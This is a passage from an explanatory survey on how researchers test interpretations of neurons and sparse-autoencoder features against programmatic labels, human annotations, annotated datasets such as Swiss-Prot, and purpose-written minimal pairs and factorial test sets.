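1 − ( (1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1) ) / σ²(v)

Here β is the base rate of the label and σ² is the variance. The result is 1 if the activation has one value wherever the label is present and another wherever it is absent, and 0 if the average activation is the same in both cases. For a yes-or-no label, it equals the square of the correlation. The Arabic and DNA features above would therefore score about 0.55 and 0.64.

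The most common type of neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found fires on one particular word or part of a word. Even this label needs care, because a common word such as "on" often has four tokens (with or without a capital, and with or without a preceding space), and neurons that look like duplicates sometimes respond differently to the four. Other neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it. Gurnee and colleagues found such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters.

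*Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) uses a simpler test, counting how many different tokens, or short sequences of tokens, are needed to account for at least 95 percent of a neuron's activations. If a handful is enough, the neuron looks like a detector for those tokens. But the count includes only the places where the neuron is active, so it would be the same for a neuron that fires on every "on" and one that fires on a tenth of them.

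Gurnee and colleagues took grammar labels from spaCy, a program that marks each word's part of speech, grammatical role and properties such as number and tense. They found neurons for negation, plurals and particular verb forms. These labels are less reliable than a check for digits because parsers make mistakes. A parser also uses the whole sentence, while the model has only the words so far. In "The old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but the model can't determine this from "The old man" alone, so a noun neuron that fires on "man" would unfairly count as wrong.

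Running hundreds of tests on every neuron is also a search for an interpretation. The highest-scoring label is only the best of those someone thought to write, and it still needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

### Exact labels from board games

A program can sometimes label facts that appear nowhere in the text. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and capture each other's discs by surrounding them. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the list of moves and the fixed rules determine a unique board at every step, so a program can replay the game and label the contents of every square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a language model on Othello transcripts without giving it any knowledge of the rules or the board, so it learned whatever it represents about the board from lists of moves.

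Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used such labels in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* to evaluate SAEs trained on an Othello model and a chess model. Each label is a function that takes a board and returns 0 or 1. For chess, 768 of these functions check whether a given type of piece is on a given square. Others test strategic facts, such as whether the player to move is in check or whether a piece is pinned, meaning it can't move without exposing its king.

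For each property, they searched the SAE's features for the one that matched it best. They counted a feature as firing when its value exceeded a chosen fraction of its maximum, and tried fractions from 0 to 0.9. They scored each match by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A search over thousands of features will usually find one with a fairly high score, so they repeated the search on a model with the same design but random weights. They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that learn from the labels and can use everything in the layer at once. Some of the results for chess are below.

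| Property | Best feature, trained model | Best feature, random model | Probe, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| Player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Fork (an attack on several major pieces) | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Pin | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Piece on a given square (average) | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.98 |

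The score of 0.96 for the queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 from the random model, which has learned nothing, so it is much weaker evidence than it would seem without that comparison. Karvonen and colleagues explain that scores can be high when a property correlates with the move number or with surface patterns in the text. Queens, for example, tend to leave the board as the game goes on. Training makes almost no difference to the score for "can give check".

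The feature for being in check could also get its perfect score of 1.00 by detecting only a plus sign at the end of the opponent's last move. Chess notation marks checking moves with a plus sign, and the transcripts in the paper include it. The control doesn't rule this out, because a random network may be unable to carry the information from the plus sign to the position where the researchers measured it. Deleting the plus signs from a set of transcripts, which leaves the board unchanged, would show whether the feature detects check or only the plus sign.

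Karvonen and colleagues did remove another shortcut of this kind by excluding pieces on their starting squares from the labels. Early in a game most pieces are still on those squares, so much of the board can be predicted from the position in the text alone. They excluded these pieces because an SAE trained on the model's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, reconstructed the board with an F1 of 0.52 when the labels included them and only 0.01 when they didn't.

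Labels can be exact and still use the wrong categories. Earlier work on both games had found that linear probes could read the board from the model in terms of "mine" and "yours", but not in terms of white and black. A feature for "my king is pinned" would look unreliable against labels for "the white king is pinned", because it would match them only on White's turns. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by recording activations only when White was about to move, so that "mine" always meant white. One feature they describe seemed to detect a knight on either e2 or e7, which are on opposite sides of the board. It makes more sense as "an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back row".

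The average for individual squares is also low because many features respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Whenever such a feature fires, there is a pawn on e4, but the feature doesn't fire on most boards with a pawn there. Karvonen and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which combines features. In 1,000 games they found every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for a given property, and in another 1,000 they predicted that property whenever any of those features fired. The best chess SAE reached an F1 of 0.85 on this measure. When each property had to match a single feature, the best F1 was 0.48. The same method would suit Arabic script, where some features fire on text that others miss.

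Fork and pin have low scores in every column, possibly because of how the model represents them. Even a probe trained on the labels reaches only 0.68 for forks, so the model may not represent forks in a form that a single direction could capture. If so, failing to match the exact label is not a fault of the SAE. The researchers also chose the list of properties based on what they know about chess, so a feature that tracks a property they did not think of gets no credit.

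### Explanations written as patterns

*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) derives the rule from the neuron, whereas people write the rule in the work described so far. The program starts with texts that activate the neuron strongly and keeps only enough of the preceding context for the neuron to reach half its original activation. It then replaces each remaining token with a blank to find which ones affect the activation. Another language model suggests substitutes for those tokens, and the program keeps the substitutes that still activate the neuron. This produces a set of short token sequences with wildcards, which a computer can match against new text to predict where the neuron fires. One pattern matches "except" when any of several other words comes before it. The process took about 48 hours on one graphics processor for all 18,432 neurons of a six-layer model.

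These patterns are explanations to be tested and can't serve as independent labels, because the program derived them from the neuron's own activations. Foote and colleagues tested them on texts that the program had not used, but took those texts from the same top-twenty lists, so a good result applies only to texts that activate the neuron strongly.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies an improved version of the method to SAE features and builds the patterns from a random sample of activations. The paper describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" gets a high score on a standard automated test, although the feature does not fire on most other uses of the word. Catching this error requires checking many places where the explanation predicts a firing. That takes a great deal of compute if a large language model makes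 each prediction and little if a pattern does, which is why the paper uses patterns. In one example, the feature fired at 97 percent of the positions that the pattern matched, and the pattern matched 56 percent of the positions where the feature fired. In another, the figures were 6 and 5 percent. (The paper calls the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here.) The paper acknowledges that such patterns capture only very simple behavior.

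*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language meant to be as strict as regular expressions but to match a wider range of text. It has three basic elements. A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color". The lexeme "color" also matches "colors" and "coloring", and the field "color" matches "red" and "blue". A description can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional, or restrict it to a context such as politics.

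A language model writes these descriptions from examples, as it does plain-English ones, and they were about as accurate as the plain-English ones and more consistent. When Boggust and colleagues gave the model different examples of the same feature, it produced an identical description 33.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent and 0 percent for two plain-English methods. The wording still changed with the examples about two-thirds of the time.

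They also asked 24 AI experts to read a description and write three phrases that should activate the feature and a near miss that should not. On 9 of 12 features, people did as well or better with the structured descriptions than with the plain English ones, which often contained extra detail that misled them. For example, one feature fires on variants of "expected to", and its English description added that the phrase indicates anticipation, so one participant offered "He does not know meaning of the phrase expected to" as a near miss. The feature fired strongly on it. But short patterns can leave out too much. Given "Days of the week", people wrote just "Monday", which barely activated a feature that responds to days within full sentences.

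A computer can't run a semantic regex as it runs a regular expression, so Boggust and colleagues had a language model judge whether a text matched. Still, the elements of their language show fairly well which concepts a program could label by itself. Symbols require only string matching, once someone has decided whether "fruit" includes "Fruit", and lexemes require a table of word forms. Some fields, such as the days of the week, are short lists, but others are open-ended and have unclear boundaries. For example, the field "musician" described a feature that fires on names like "Taylor Swift", but it would also seem to include the word "guitarist". To label a context such as politics, a person or a model has to read the passage.

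A program can label even an abstract concept without error if the concept has an exact definition. The rules of chess define a pin, for example, but politics has no such definition. This probably limits rules more in the later parts of a network, since Boggust and colleagues found that descriptions of features in later layers had more parts and relied more on fields. Gurnee and colleagues ran into the same limit with neurons for topics and places, which they call "much harder to algorithmically supervise". Their best substitutes were the part of the training collection that a text came from and a set of topics that they had labelled by hand, and they say that many interpretable neurons remained uncategorized. One of their neurons fires on places in Canada. A list of Canadian cities would label "Toronto" correctly, but "London" could be in Ontario or in England, and a reader can tell which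 only from the surrounding text.

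## Labels from people and from annotated datasets

People can label concepts that no program can, such as places in Canada, though they work slowly and don't always agree. A researcher can ask people to label text for the test, or use a dataset that others annotated for another purpose.

### Guidelines, blinding and sampling

Annotators work from written guidelines, which extend the labelling specification to hard cases. For the neuron that fires on places in Canada, the guidelines would have to specify whether to mark "Canadian", "the Toronto Raptors", an invented town in Manitoba, and "the capital" when it means Ottawa. No one foresees every case, so it helps to start with a trial round in which all the annotators label the same passages, compare their marks and add a rule wherever they disagreed. The trial passages should stay out of the test, because the new rules were written to fit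 them.

The guidelines also need to specify how much of the text annotators may use, since most language models process each word using only that word and the ones before it. For "London, Ontario", one solution is to show annotators only the text up to and including "London" and let them answer "can't tell" if it's unclear which city is meant.

Annotators should not see the activations. Most tools for browsing features highlight the tokens on which a feature fires, and someone who sees the highlighting will tend to label doubtful cases to match it. It is safer to give annotators plain text in random order, with no sign of where the feature fired.

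The sample should cover the whole range of activations, since a feature that is accurate when it fires strongly can be unreliable when it fires weakly. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is an early example that examined neurons in Inception v1 that respond to curves. The researchers sampled images from across one neuron's activation range and sorted them by hand into those with and without a curve. Nearly all of the strongest activations came from curves, and the share fell as activations weakened.

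Weak activations matter less when each token is weighted by its activation than when all tokens count equally. Suppose a feature fires at 0.1 on 900 tokens that lack the concept and at 5 on 100 tokens that have it. Its precision is 0.1, but 85 percent of its total activation falls on the concept. Bricken and colleagues use a plot weighted by activation, which they credit to Cammarata and colleagues, and report that most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic script. The weighted figure is informative if strong activations affect the model more, but it shouldn't replace the unweighted one.

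Positions where the feature doesn't fire are harder to sample. Suppose a feature fires on 2,000 of a million tokens. Annotators label 200 of those and find the concept in 150, so the feature catches about 1,500 cases. They also label 1,000 tokens where it doesn't fire and find the concept in one. Each token in this second sample represents 998 tokens, so the feature misses about 1,000 cases, and its recall is about 0.6. Pooling the labels without weighting them would give a recall of 150/151, or 0.99. The weighted estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the second sample. It would have been 0.43 if the annotators had found two cases there, and 1 if they had found none.

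To get a stable estimate of recall, annotators must label many more tokens on which the feature is inactive, or the researcher must find likely cases without using the feature. For places in Canada, one could search for passages that contain any name from a Canadian gazetteer and have annotators remove those that refer to places elsewhere, such as London, England. The resulting recall covers only cases that the search can find, so it excludes references that don't name the place, such as "the capital".

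### Agreement between annotators

If only one person labels the text, no one can tell which labels reflect the concept and which reflect that person's habits. Two people's labels can be compared by the share of tokens they label the same, but this share is nearly always high for a rare concept. If annotators A and B each mark 10 of 1,000 tokens as places in Canada, and only 5 of their marks coincide, they still agree on 99% of the tokens.

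| | B marks the token | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A marks the token | 5 | 5 |
| A does not | 5 | 985 |

They agree on 990 tokens, or 99 percent, although each of them rejects half of what the other marked. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement, and pₑ is the share one would expect if both annotators had scattered their marks at random. By chance, both would mark a given token with probability 0.01 × 0.01, and both would leave it unmarked with probability 0.99 × 0.99. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.9802, so

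κ = (0.99 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) = 0.0098 / 0.0198 ≈ 0.5

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If A and B marked none of the same tokens, they would still agree on 98 percent of the tokens, but kappa would be slightly below 0.

A kappa of 0.5 also limits what the test can show, because a feature that fired on exactly the ten tokens A marked would have a precision and recall of only 0.5 against B's labels. One more or one fewer shared mark would change the kappa by about 0.1, so a thousand tokens are too few to measure agreement on a concept this rare.

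In their study of BERT, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators judge whether sets of ten sentences shared a pattern. They published the counts of these judgments but didn't calculate kappa. The counts don't show which annotator saw the pattern when only one did, so we can calculate only a range for kappa from them.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | Only one did | Raw agreement | Kappa |
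|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's list | 20 | 3 | 2 | 92% | 0.7 |
| Top of a random direction's list | 27 | 0 | 6 | 82% | −0.1 to 0 |
| Random draw | 4 | 14 | 11 | 62% | 0.1 to 0.3 |

For random directions, the annotators agreed on 82 percent of the sets, but kappa was no better than chance. At least one of them saw a pattern in every set, and two people who say "yes" almost every time will often agree whatever they are looking at. The low kappa therefore doesn't mean that they were careless. Kappa is hard to interpret when nearly every item gets the same label, so researchers should publish the counts along with it.

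The random draws support using a second annotator. On average, each annotator saw a pattern in about a third of them, but both saw one in only 14 percent, so requiring both to see a pattern removed more than half of the false patterns. It would not remove the ones that most readers would see, such as a run of sentences that happen to share a topic.

### A blinded comparison of features and neurons

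Bricken and colleagues trusted human judgment more than any automatic measure of interpretability, so they had one person score SAE features and neurons without knowing which were which. They divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and drew examples evenly from them, because they had come to think their earlier work relied too much on top examples.

The annotator formed an interpretation after looking at examples from the whole range and at the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. The annotator then used this rubric to score separate intervals against that interpretation.

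| What the annotator rated | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the tokens the unit makes more likely fit it | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, whether a clear gap in effect size separates them from the rest | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because the one-point item applies only when the item above it falls short of full marks. The annotator scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the annotator could not form a hypothesis. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable but called this cutoff very subjective. The interpretations fit strong activations better than weak ones.

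The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors and had helped write the rubric. This matters more for the scores themselves than for the comparison between features and neurons, because a lenient annotator would have been lenient with both. The neurons' median score of 0 is also evidence that Jermyn wasn't seeing patterns everywhere. But with only one annotator, we can't calculate kappa or know whether someone else would have given the features a 12 or an 8. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since someone who has spent months with SAE features might recognize one by its tidy list of examples and expect it to score well.

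The medians also don't measure how accurate the interpretations are. Only 5 of the 14 points depend on which tokens activate the unit, while 6 are for confidence and specificity. No item tests whether the unit fires wherever the concept occurs, so a feature that fired on only a tenth of all Arabic text could get full marks. The annotator could also see the activations, because the display put strongly activating tokens in bold. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of the 4,096 features before scoring because they were dead or fired on fewer than one token in a million. The study is good evidence that the SAE's remaining features are easier to interpret than the model's neurons, but it doesn't replace labels made by someone who can't see the activations.

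### Datasets that others have annotated

Labelling by hand is slow, and 412 intervals are few for an SAE with thousands of features. With datasets that people have already annotated, researchers can test every unit in a network. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this for image networks by combining several labelled image collections. The labels covered about 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colors. For most concepts, people had marked the exact pixels.

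For each unit, Bau and colleagues set a threshold that its activation exceeds at 0.5 percent of positions, and marked the image regions where the activation was above it. They then divided the number of pixels in both the marked region and the concept's outline by the number in either. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the regions coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. They called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the ratio exceeded 0.04.

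A unit with a precision and recall of just under 0.08 would reach this bar. The bar is low partly because the threshold lets a unit fire on only 0.5 percent of pixels, which can't cover much of a common concept. If the sky fills 10 percent of all pixels, a unit that fires only on sky still can't score above 0.05. "Detector" here means that the unit matches the concept better than it matches the other concepts on the list, and it may still miss nearly all of the concept's pixels.

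In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used annotated data to train sparse probes, classifiers that predict a label from only a few neurons, for more than 100 concepts in seven language models. When they limited a probe to one neuron, they found the neuron that best predicted the label. Because they used the labels to select that neuron, only its score on separate text counts as evidence.

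In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap looked for neurons that could detect harmful text, and selected them without using labels. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of the neurons, and a readout of what each neuron adds to the model's output. Shone and Dunlap then compared the neurons' activations with labelled text. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

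Comparing a neuron with keyword search is a more useful test of an interpretation than comparing it with a trained classifier. A neuron that responded only to words such as "bomb" should do no better than a list of those words. Doing worse than a trained classifier is weaker evidence against an interpretation, because the classifier learns from the labels exactly what the dataset counts as harmful. A neuron might be accurately described as firing on instructions for making weapons and still miss every example of fraud.

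### Protein features and Swiss-Prot

Biologists have annotated proteins for decades, so protein models are well suited to tests that use existing labels. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on the six layers of one such model, ESM-2, and turned each layer's 320 neurons into 10,240 features. They took their labels from Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part of a large protein database. Swiss-Prot annotations include where a protein binds metals and where a known domain (a distinct region of the chain) begins and ends.

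Simon and Zou sampled 50,000 proteins and split them in half. On the first half, they compared every feature with 433 concepts at five thresholds, from 0 to 0.8 of the feature's maximum, and kept the best threshold for each feature-concept pair. To exclude chance matches among the millions of pairs, they counted only those whose F1 exceeded 0.5 on both halves.

Simon and Zou also had to change the definition of recall. One of their features fires on two particular amino acids in a domain called tyrosine recombinase. In the test set, it fired in all 45 examples of the domain and never outside it, but its recall per amino acid was 0.011 because each domain is hundreds of amino acids long. They therefore counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. They still calculated precision per amino acid.

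Long domains are easy to hit by chance under this definition. A feature that fired at random on 1 percent of amino acids would hit 87 percent of domains that are 200 amino acids long. Its precision would equal the base rate, so its F1 would still be low for a rare concept, but recall means little by itself. The change also alters what is claimed about the feature. Its behavior fits "two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains" much better than "tyrosine recombinase domains".

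In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. A layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the gap is much smaller as a share of units, about 25 percent against 14 percent. Simon and Zou treat the difference in counts as strong evidence for superposition, but the number of different concepts matched is more persuasive, at 143 for features and 15 for neurons, although a larger set of units also has more chances to match each concept. Simon and Zou had also chosen each layer's SAE from 20 candidates by how well it matched Swiss-Prot, an advantage the neurons didn't have.

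A control with shuffled weights gives clearer evidence. SAEs trained on the shuffled model had no features that matched the biological concepts, but hundreds that each matched a single type of amino acid. The input alone can therefore produce a match with "glycine" but not with a binding site, so a glycine match is little evidence of what the model has learned.

### Missing annotations and categories that don't fit

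In most databases, a missing label can mean either that the concept is absent or that no one has checked for it. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* explains that identifying a motif (a short pattern with a function) experimentally requires finding regions that share the function and then aligning them. As of 2025, a leading motif database contained only about 350 motifs. If a feature fires on every instance of a motif and nowhere else, but curators have labeled only four in five instances, its measured precision will be 0.8.

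Simon and Zou found several apparent false alarms of this kind. One feature fires on a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that activated it strongly had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The exception had a very similar sequence around that position, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the protein. InterPro confirms only that the protein contains the motif, so the evidence for its exact position is the similar sequence. A second feature pointed to missing labels for a domain called peptidase S1, which other databases also list. A third suggests binding sites in a group of enzymes, but Simon and Zou had no outside confirmation of these sites and say they need further validation.

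These cases show that labels can be missing, but not how often a missing label causes an apparent false alarm. Estimating that would require checking a random sample of false alarms. The checks should also include positions where the feature is inactive, since otherwise every correction will raise the feature's score.

The available categories may also be wrong for the feature. Three features in the protein model all matched the label for one kind of beta barrel, a barrel-shaped structure found in a family of receptors. One fired almost only on that kind and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two scored lower, at 0.79 and 0.61, because the label was too narrow for them, not because they were unreliable. They also fired on other beta barrels, and might have scored higher than the first against a label for beta barrels in general.

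In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) studied a network trained on a dataset with labels for aircraft families, such as the Airbus A330, but not for aircraft parts. One SAE feature responded mainly to flap track fairings, the pods under the rear edge of a wing. Among the 50 image patches that activated the feature most strongly, the A330 was the most common family, but only 36 percent of the patches came from A330 images. Judged by the family labels alone, the feature looks like a poor A330 detector. To test the interpretation "flap track fairings", someone would have to outline the fairings in the images.

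Many features have no suitable category. Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than a fifth of the protein features across all layers. Some of the rest may be meaningless, but one that Simon and Zou examined detects the hexapeptide beta helix, a structural motif for which Swiss-Prot has no annotations. Specialists often have to interpret such features. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, a study of how small antibodies withstand heat, reports that interpreting individual features still depends heavily on experts. Testing their interpretations then requires new labels, and the researcher must again write guidelines for them.

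### The choice of corpus

Even complete labels in the right categories test a feature only on the text they cover. For example, neuron 221 in BERT seemed to detect questions about songs on Quora but sentences beginning with dates on Wikipedia. Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across their four datasets. Shone and Dunlap list this instability among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons.

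Some of the patterns that Bolukbasi and colleagues found are real trends, but only within one dataset. They tracked how often particular words appeared as a neuron's activation rose. In the novels, the frequency rose or fell steadily for 27 percent of neuron-word pairs. Only 7.4 percent did so in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia datasets. A researcher who labelled only novels could therefore find a strong, repeatable match and wrongly conclude that it describes what the neuron responds to in general.

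The threshold may not carry over to another dataset either. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's ten highest activations in one dataset with its ten highest in another. In 62 percent of these comparisons, all ten in one dataset were higher than all ten in the other. A threshold that selects a neuron's top sentences on Quora might therefore select none on Wikipedia, or thousands.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets. It is best to use the same threshold for all of them and report each dataset's scores separately, because an average can hide a failure in one of them. A dataset that lacks the concept is also useful because every firing on it is a false alarm, although recall is undefined there. For example, if the interpretation of neuron 221 is "questions about the meaning of songs", any strong activation on a collection of novels with no such questions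 counts against the interpretation.

The same issue has come up in the recent debate about whether neurons are interpretable. In the forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts Cammarata, Tigges and their colleagues used to reach their conclusions. The post argues that an explanation should predict what a model does in unfamiliar situations, because dangerous behavior is most likely to come as a surprise there. It suggests testing on gibberish, on patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Annotated datasets contain little of this material. A neuron that detects harmful requests in an ordinary dataset may not activate when the same requests are written as jailbreaks, and checking this requires labelled jailbreaks.

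## Test inputs written to contain or lack the concept

Researchers can write their own test inputs for concepts that are rare in ordinary text or that no one has annotated. For example, annotated datasets contain few jailbreaks, but a researcher can write more. Because the researcher writes each input to contain or lack the concept, they know its label before running the model. They can also write pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, which natural text seldom contains.

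### Positives, near misses and minimal pairs

Positives, the inputs that contain the concept, are the easiest to write. A researcher gives a language model the interpretation and asks for words or phrases that fit it, then for a sentence containing each one. The share of these sentences on which the feature fires is an estimate of recall.

If the interpretation is vague, the generator decides what it means. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 30 percent of the explanations in one large collection contain the phrase "related to". One of them is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover mozzarella, or all Italian food. The labelling specification has to define what counts before anyone writes a test sentence.

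A feature that fired on everything would pass a test made only of positives, so the set also needs negatives, preferably including near misses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, ranks selected activating examples as weak evidence for a feature's description and correct predictions on unseen positives and negatives as moderate evidence. It gives more weight to near misses, deliberate counterexamples, and evidence that the description doesn't fit similar features equally well.

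Words with several senses are a good source of near misses. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that detect and steer concepts in language models, includes a prompt for generating them with a language model. The model is told to insert a given word into the middle of an existing passage, in a sense that fits one concept, without mentioning a contrasting concept. To test a feature for finance, for example, the model could add "bank" to a passage about a river without mentioning money.

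A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the concept. Huang and colleagues wrote such pairs for a neuron whose explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". In one pair, the pandemic has a "negligible" impact on the economy in one sentence and a "drastic" impact in the other. The topic, the grammar and nearly all the words are the same, so they can't explain a difference in activation. But the neuron fired about as strongly on the words for large changes as on the words for small ones. Perhaps it responds to any description of how large or important something is. Testing that would require new pairs in which the replacement word doesn't describe size or importance, such as a "delayed" impact.

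Even a one-word change alters several things at once. "Drastic" and "negligible" differ in meaning, but also in spelling, frequency and perhaps number of tokens. A single pair is therefore weak evidence, and a researcher needs many pairs with different words.

The researcher must also decide what to hold constant based on the claim being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical contrast should still track that contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not stay active when that word is replaced.

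### A small factorial set

A factorial set varies two or more properties separately and includes every combination of them. Suppose all the top examples of a feature are apologies that contain "sorry". The feature may track the meaning or the word. The two usually occur together in ordinary text, so a feature that matched labels for one would mostly match labels for the other. A set of four invented sentences separates them by including an apology with "sorry", an apology without it, and two sentences that aren't apologies, one with "sorry" and one without.

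| Text | Apology | "sorry" | If the feature tracks the meaning | If it tracks the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry I broke your cup." | yes | yes | fires | fires |
| "I broke your cup. Please forgive me." | yes | no | fires | silent |
| "The house was in a sorry state." | no | yes | silent | fires |
| "The house was in good repair." | no | no | silent | silent |

Only the two middle sentences distinguish the interpretations. A feature could also fire only on "I'm sorry I broke your cup", in which case it may detect "sorry" used as an apology, a narrower interpretation than either of these.

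Real activations are graded, so it helps to calculate how much each property matters. Suppose the average activations for the four kinds of sentence, from top to bottom, are 6.0, 1.0, 5.0 and 0.2. The effect of meaning is the average for apologies minus the average for the rest, or 3.5 − 2.6 = 0.9. The effect of wording is the average with "sorry" minus the average without it, or 5.5 − 0.6 = 4.9, so this feature mostly tracks the word. Papers should still report all four averages, because the two effects alone can be misleading. If the feature had an activation of 6 on apologies with "sorry" and 0 on everything else, both effects would be 3, and a reader might wrongly conclude that either property alone was enough to activate it weakly.

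One sentence of each kind is too few. The apologies above are about cups and the other sentences are about houses, so a feature for crockery would seem to track apologies. Dozens of sentences of each kind, on matched topics, would remove this problem. The set could also include "I'm sorry for your loss", which has the word "sorry" and much of the tone of an apology but expresses sympathy.

Huang and colleagues found a neuron whose explanation was "days of the week". It also fired consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed were ones without "on" before them. These errors suggest that the preposition matters at least as much as the weekday. A test set for this neuron could cross the preposition with the type of noun, giving "on Monday", "Monday", "on Facebook" and "Facebook". Adding sentences with "on the table" would test whether the noun matters at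 all.

### Explanations that GPT-4 had rated highly

Huang and colleagues tested automated explanations from an early set that OpenAI researchers produced in 2023 by having GPT-4 explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The OpenAI researchers scored each explanation by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations, then correlating the predictions with the real values. About 1,700 explanations (the top 0.6 percent) scored 0.8 or more, and Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of these.

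To measure recall, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and had it write a sentence around each. To measure precision, they searched a large body of text for token sequences on which the neuron fired, and asked GPT-3.5 whether each sequence fit the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found that more than 95 percent of the sentences were valid, and removed the wrong or ambiguous ones. Most of the mistakes concerned spelling, since GPT-3.5 doesn't receive the individual letters in a token as input. For those cases, they used regular expressions to assign the labels.

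On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the phrases that fit their explanations, and 50 percent of the sequences that made the neurons fire fit the explanations. (Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage here.) The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. Within the sample, GPT-4's score had a correlation of only −0.1 with F1, though some weakness is expected because these scores all lay between 0.8 and 1.

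Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong explanation can get a high score. GPT-4's score used only ten texts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five random ones. A neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the explanation "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5 percent, so the error will almost never show. In a set written from the explanation, half of the positives contain "2001" and the neuron doesn't fire on them, so recall is 0.5.

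The precision of 0.50 slightly understates how well the explanations fit, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. The scores had mainly concerned strong activations, which usually fit an explanation better. The low threshold does not explain the recall of 0.64, because a higher threshold could only have lowered recall.

### Cue words without the reasoning

Several research groups have looked for SAE features that represent reasoning by picking those that fire more on worked solutions than on other text. But worked solutions also contain many cue words, such as "wait" and "let", so a feature picked this way may track only the wording. To tell the difference, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested text that had the cue words but no reasoning, and text that had reasoning but no cue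 words.

Researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each feature, they found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. Depending on the combination, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations. This threshold is low, especially since they tried several ways of inserting the tokens and kept the strongest result. At a threshold of 0.8 standard deviations, the range was 23 to 66 percent across the 14 main combinations, so many features still responded strongly to a few words out of context.

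Ma and colleagues then examined 248 features that the inserted words had hardly affected. For each feature, they used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to generate a hypothesis about the pattern it responded to, write text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrase the reasoning text that had activated it most. They counted a false alarm if text without reasoning activated the feature above half of its highest value on reasoning text, and a miss if a paraphrase activated it below a twentieth of that value. None of the 248 features passed. Some fired on openers such as "Let's break down" whether or not reasoning followed.

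Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three false alarms and three misses for each feature. If its paraphrases kept the reasoning, the result is strong evidence against the claim that any of these features responds to reasoning however it is worded. The result doesn't show how often the features are wrong in ordinary text, because even a fairly accurate detector might fail under such a persistent search.

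### New text of the same kind

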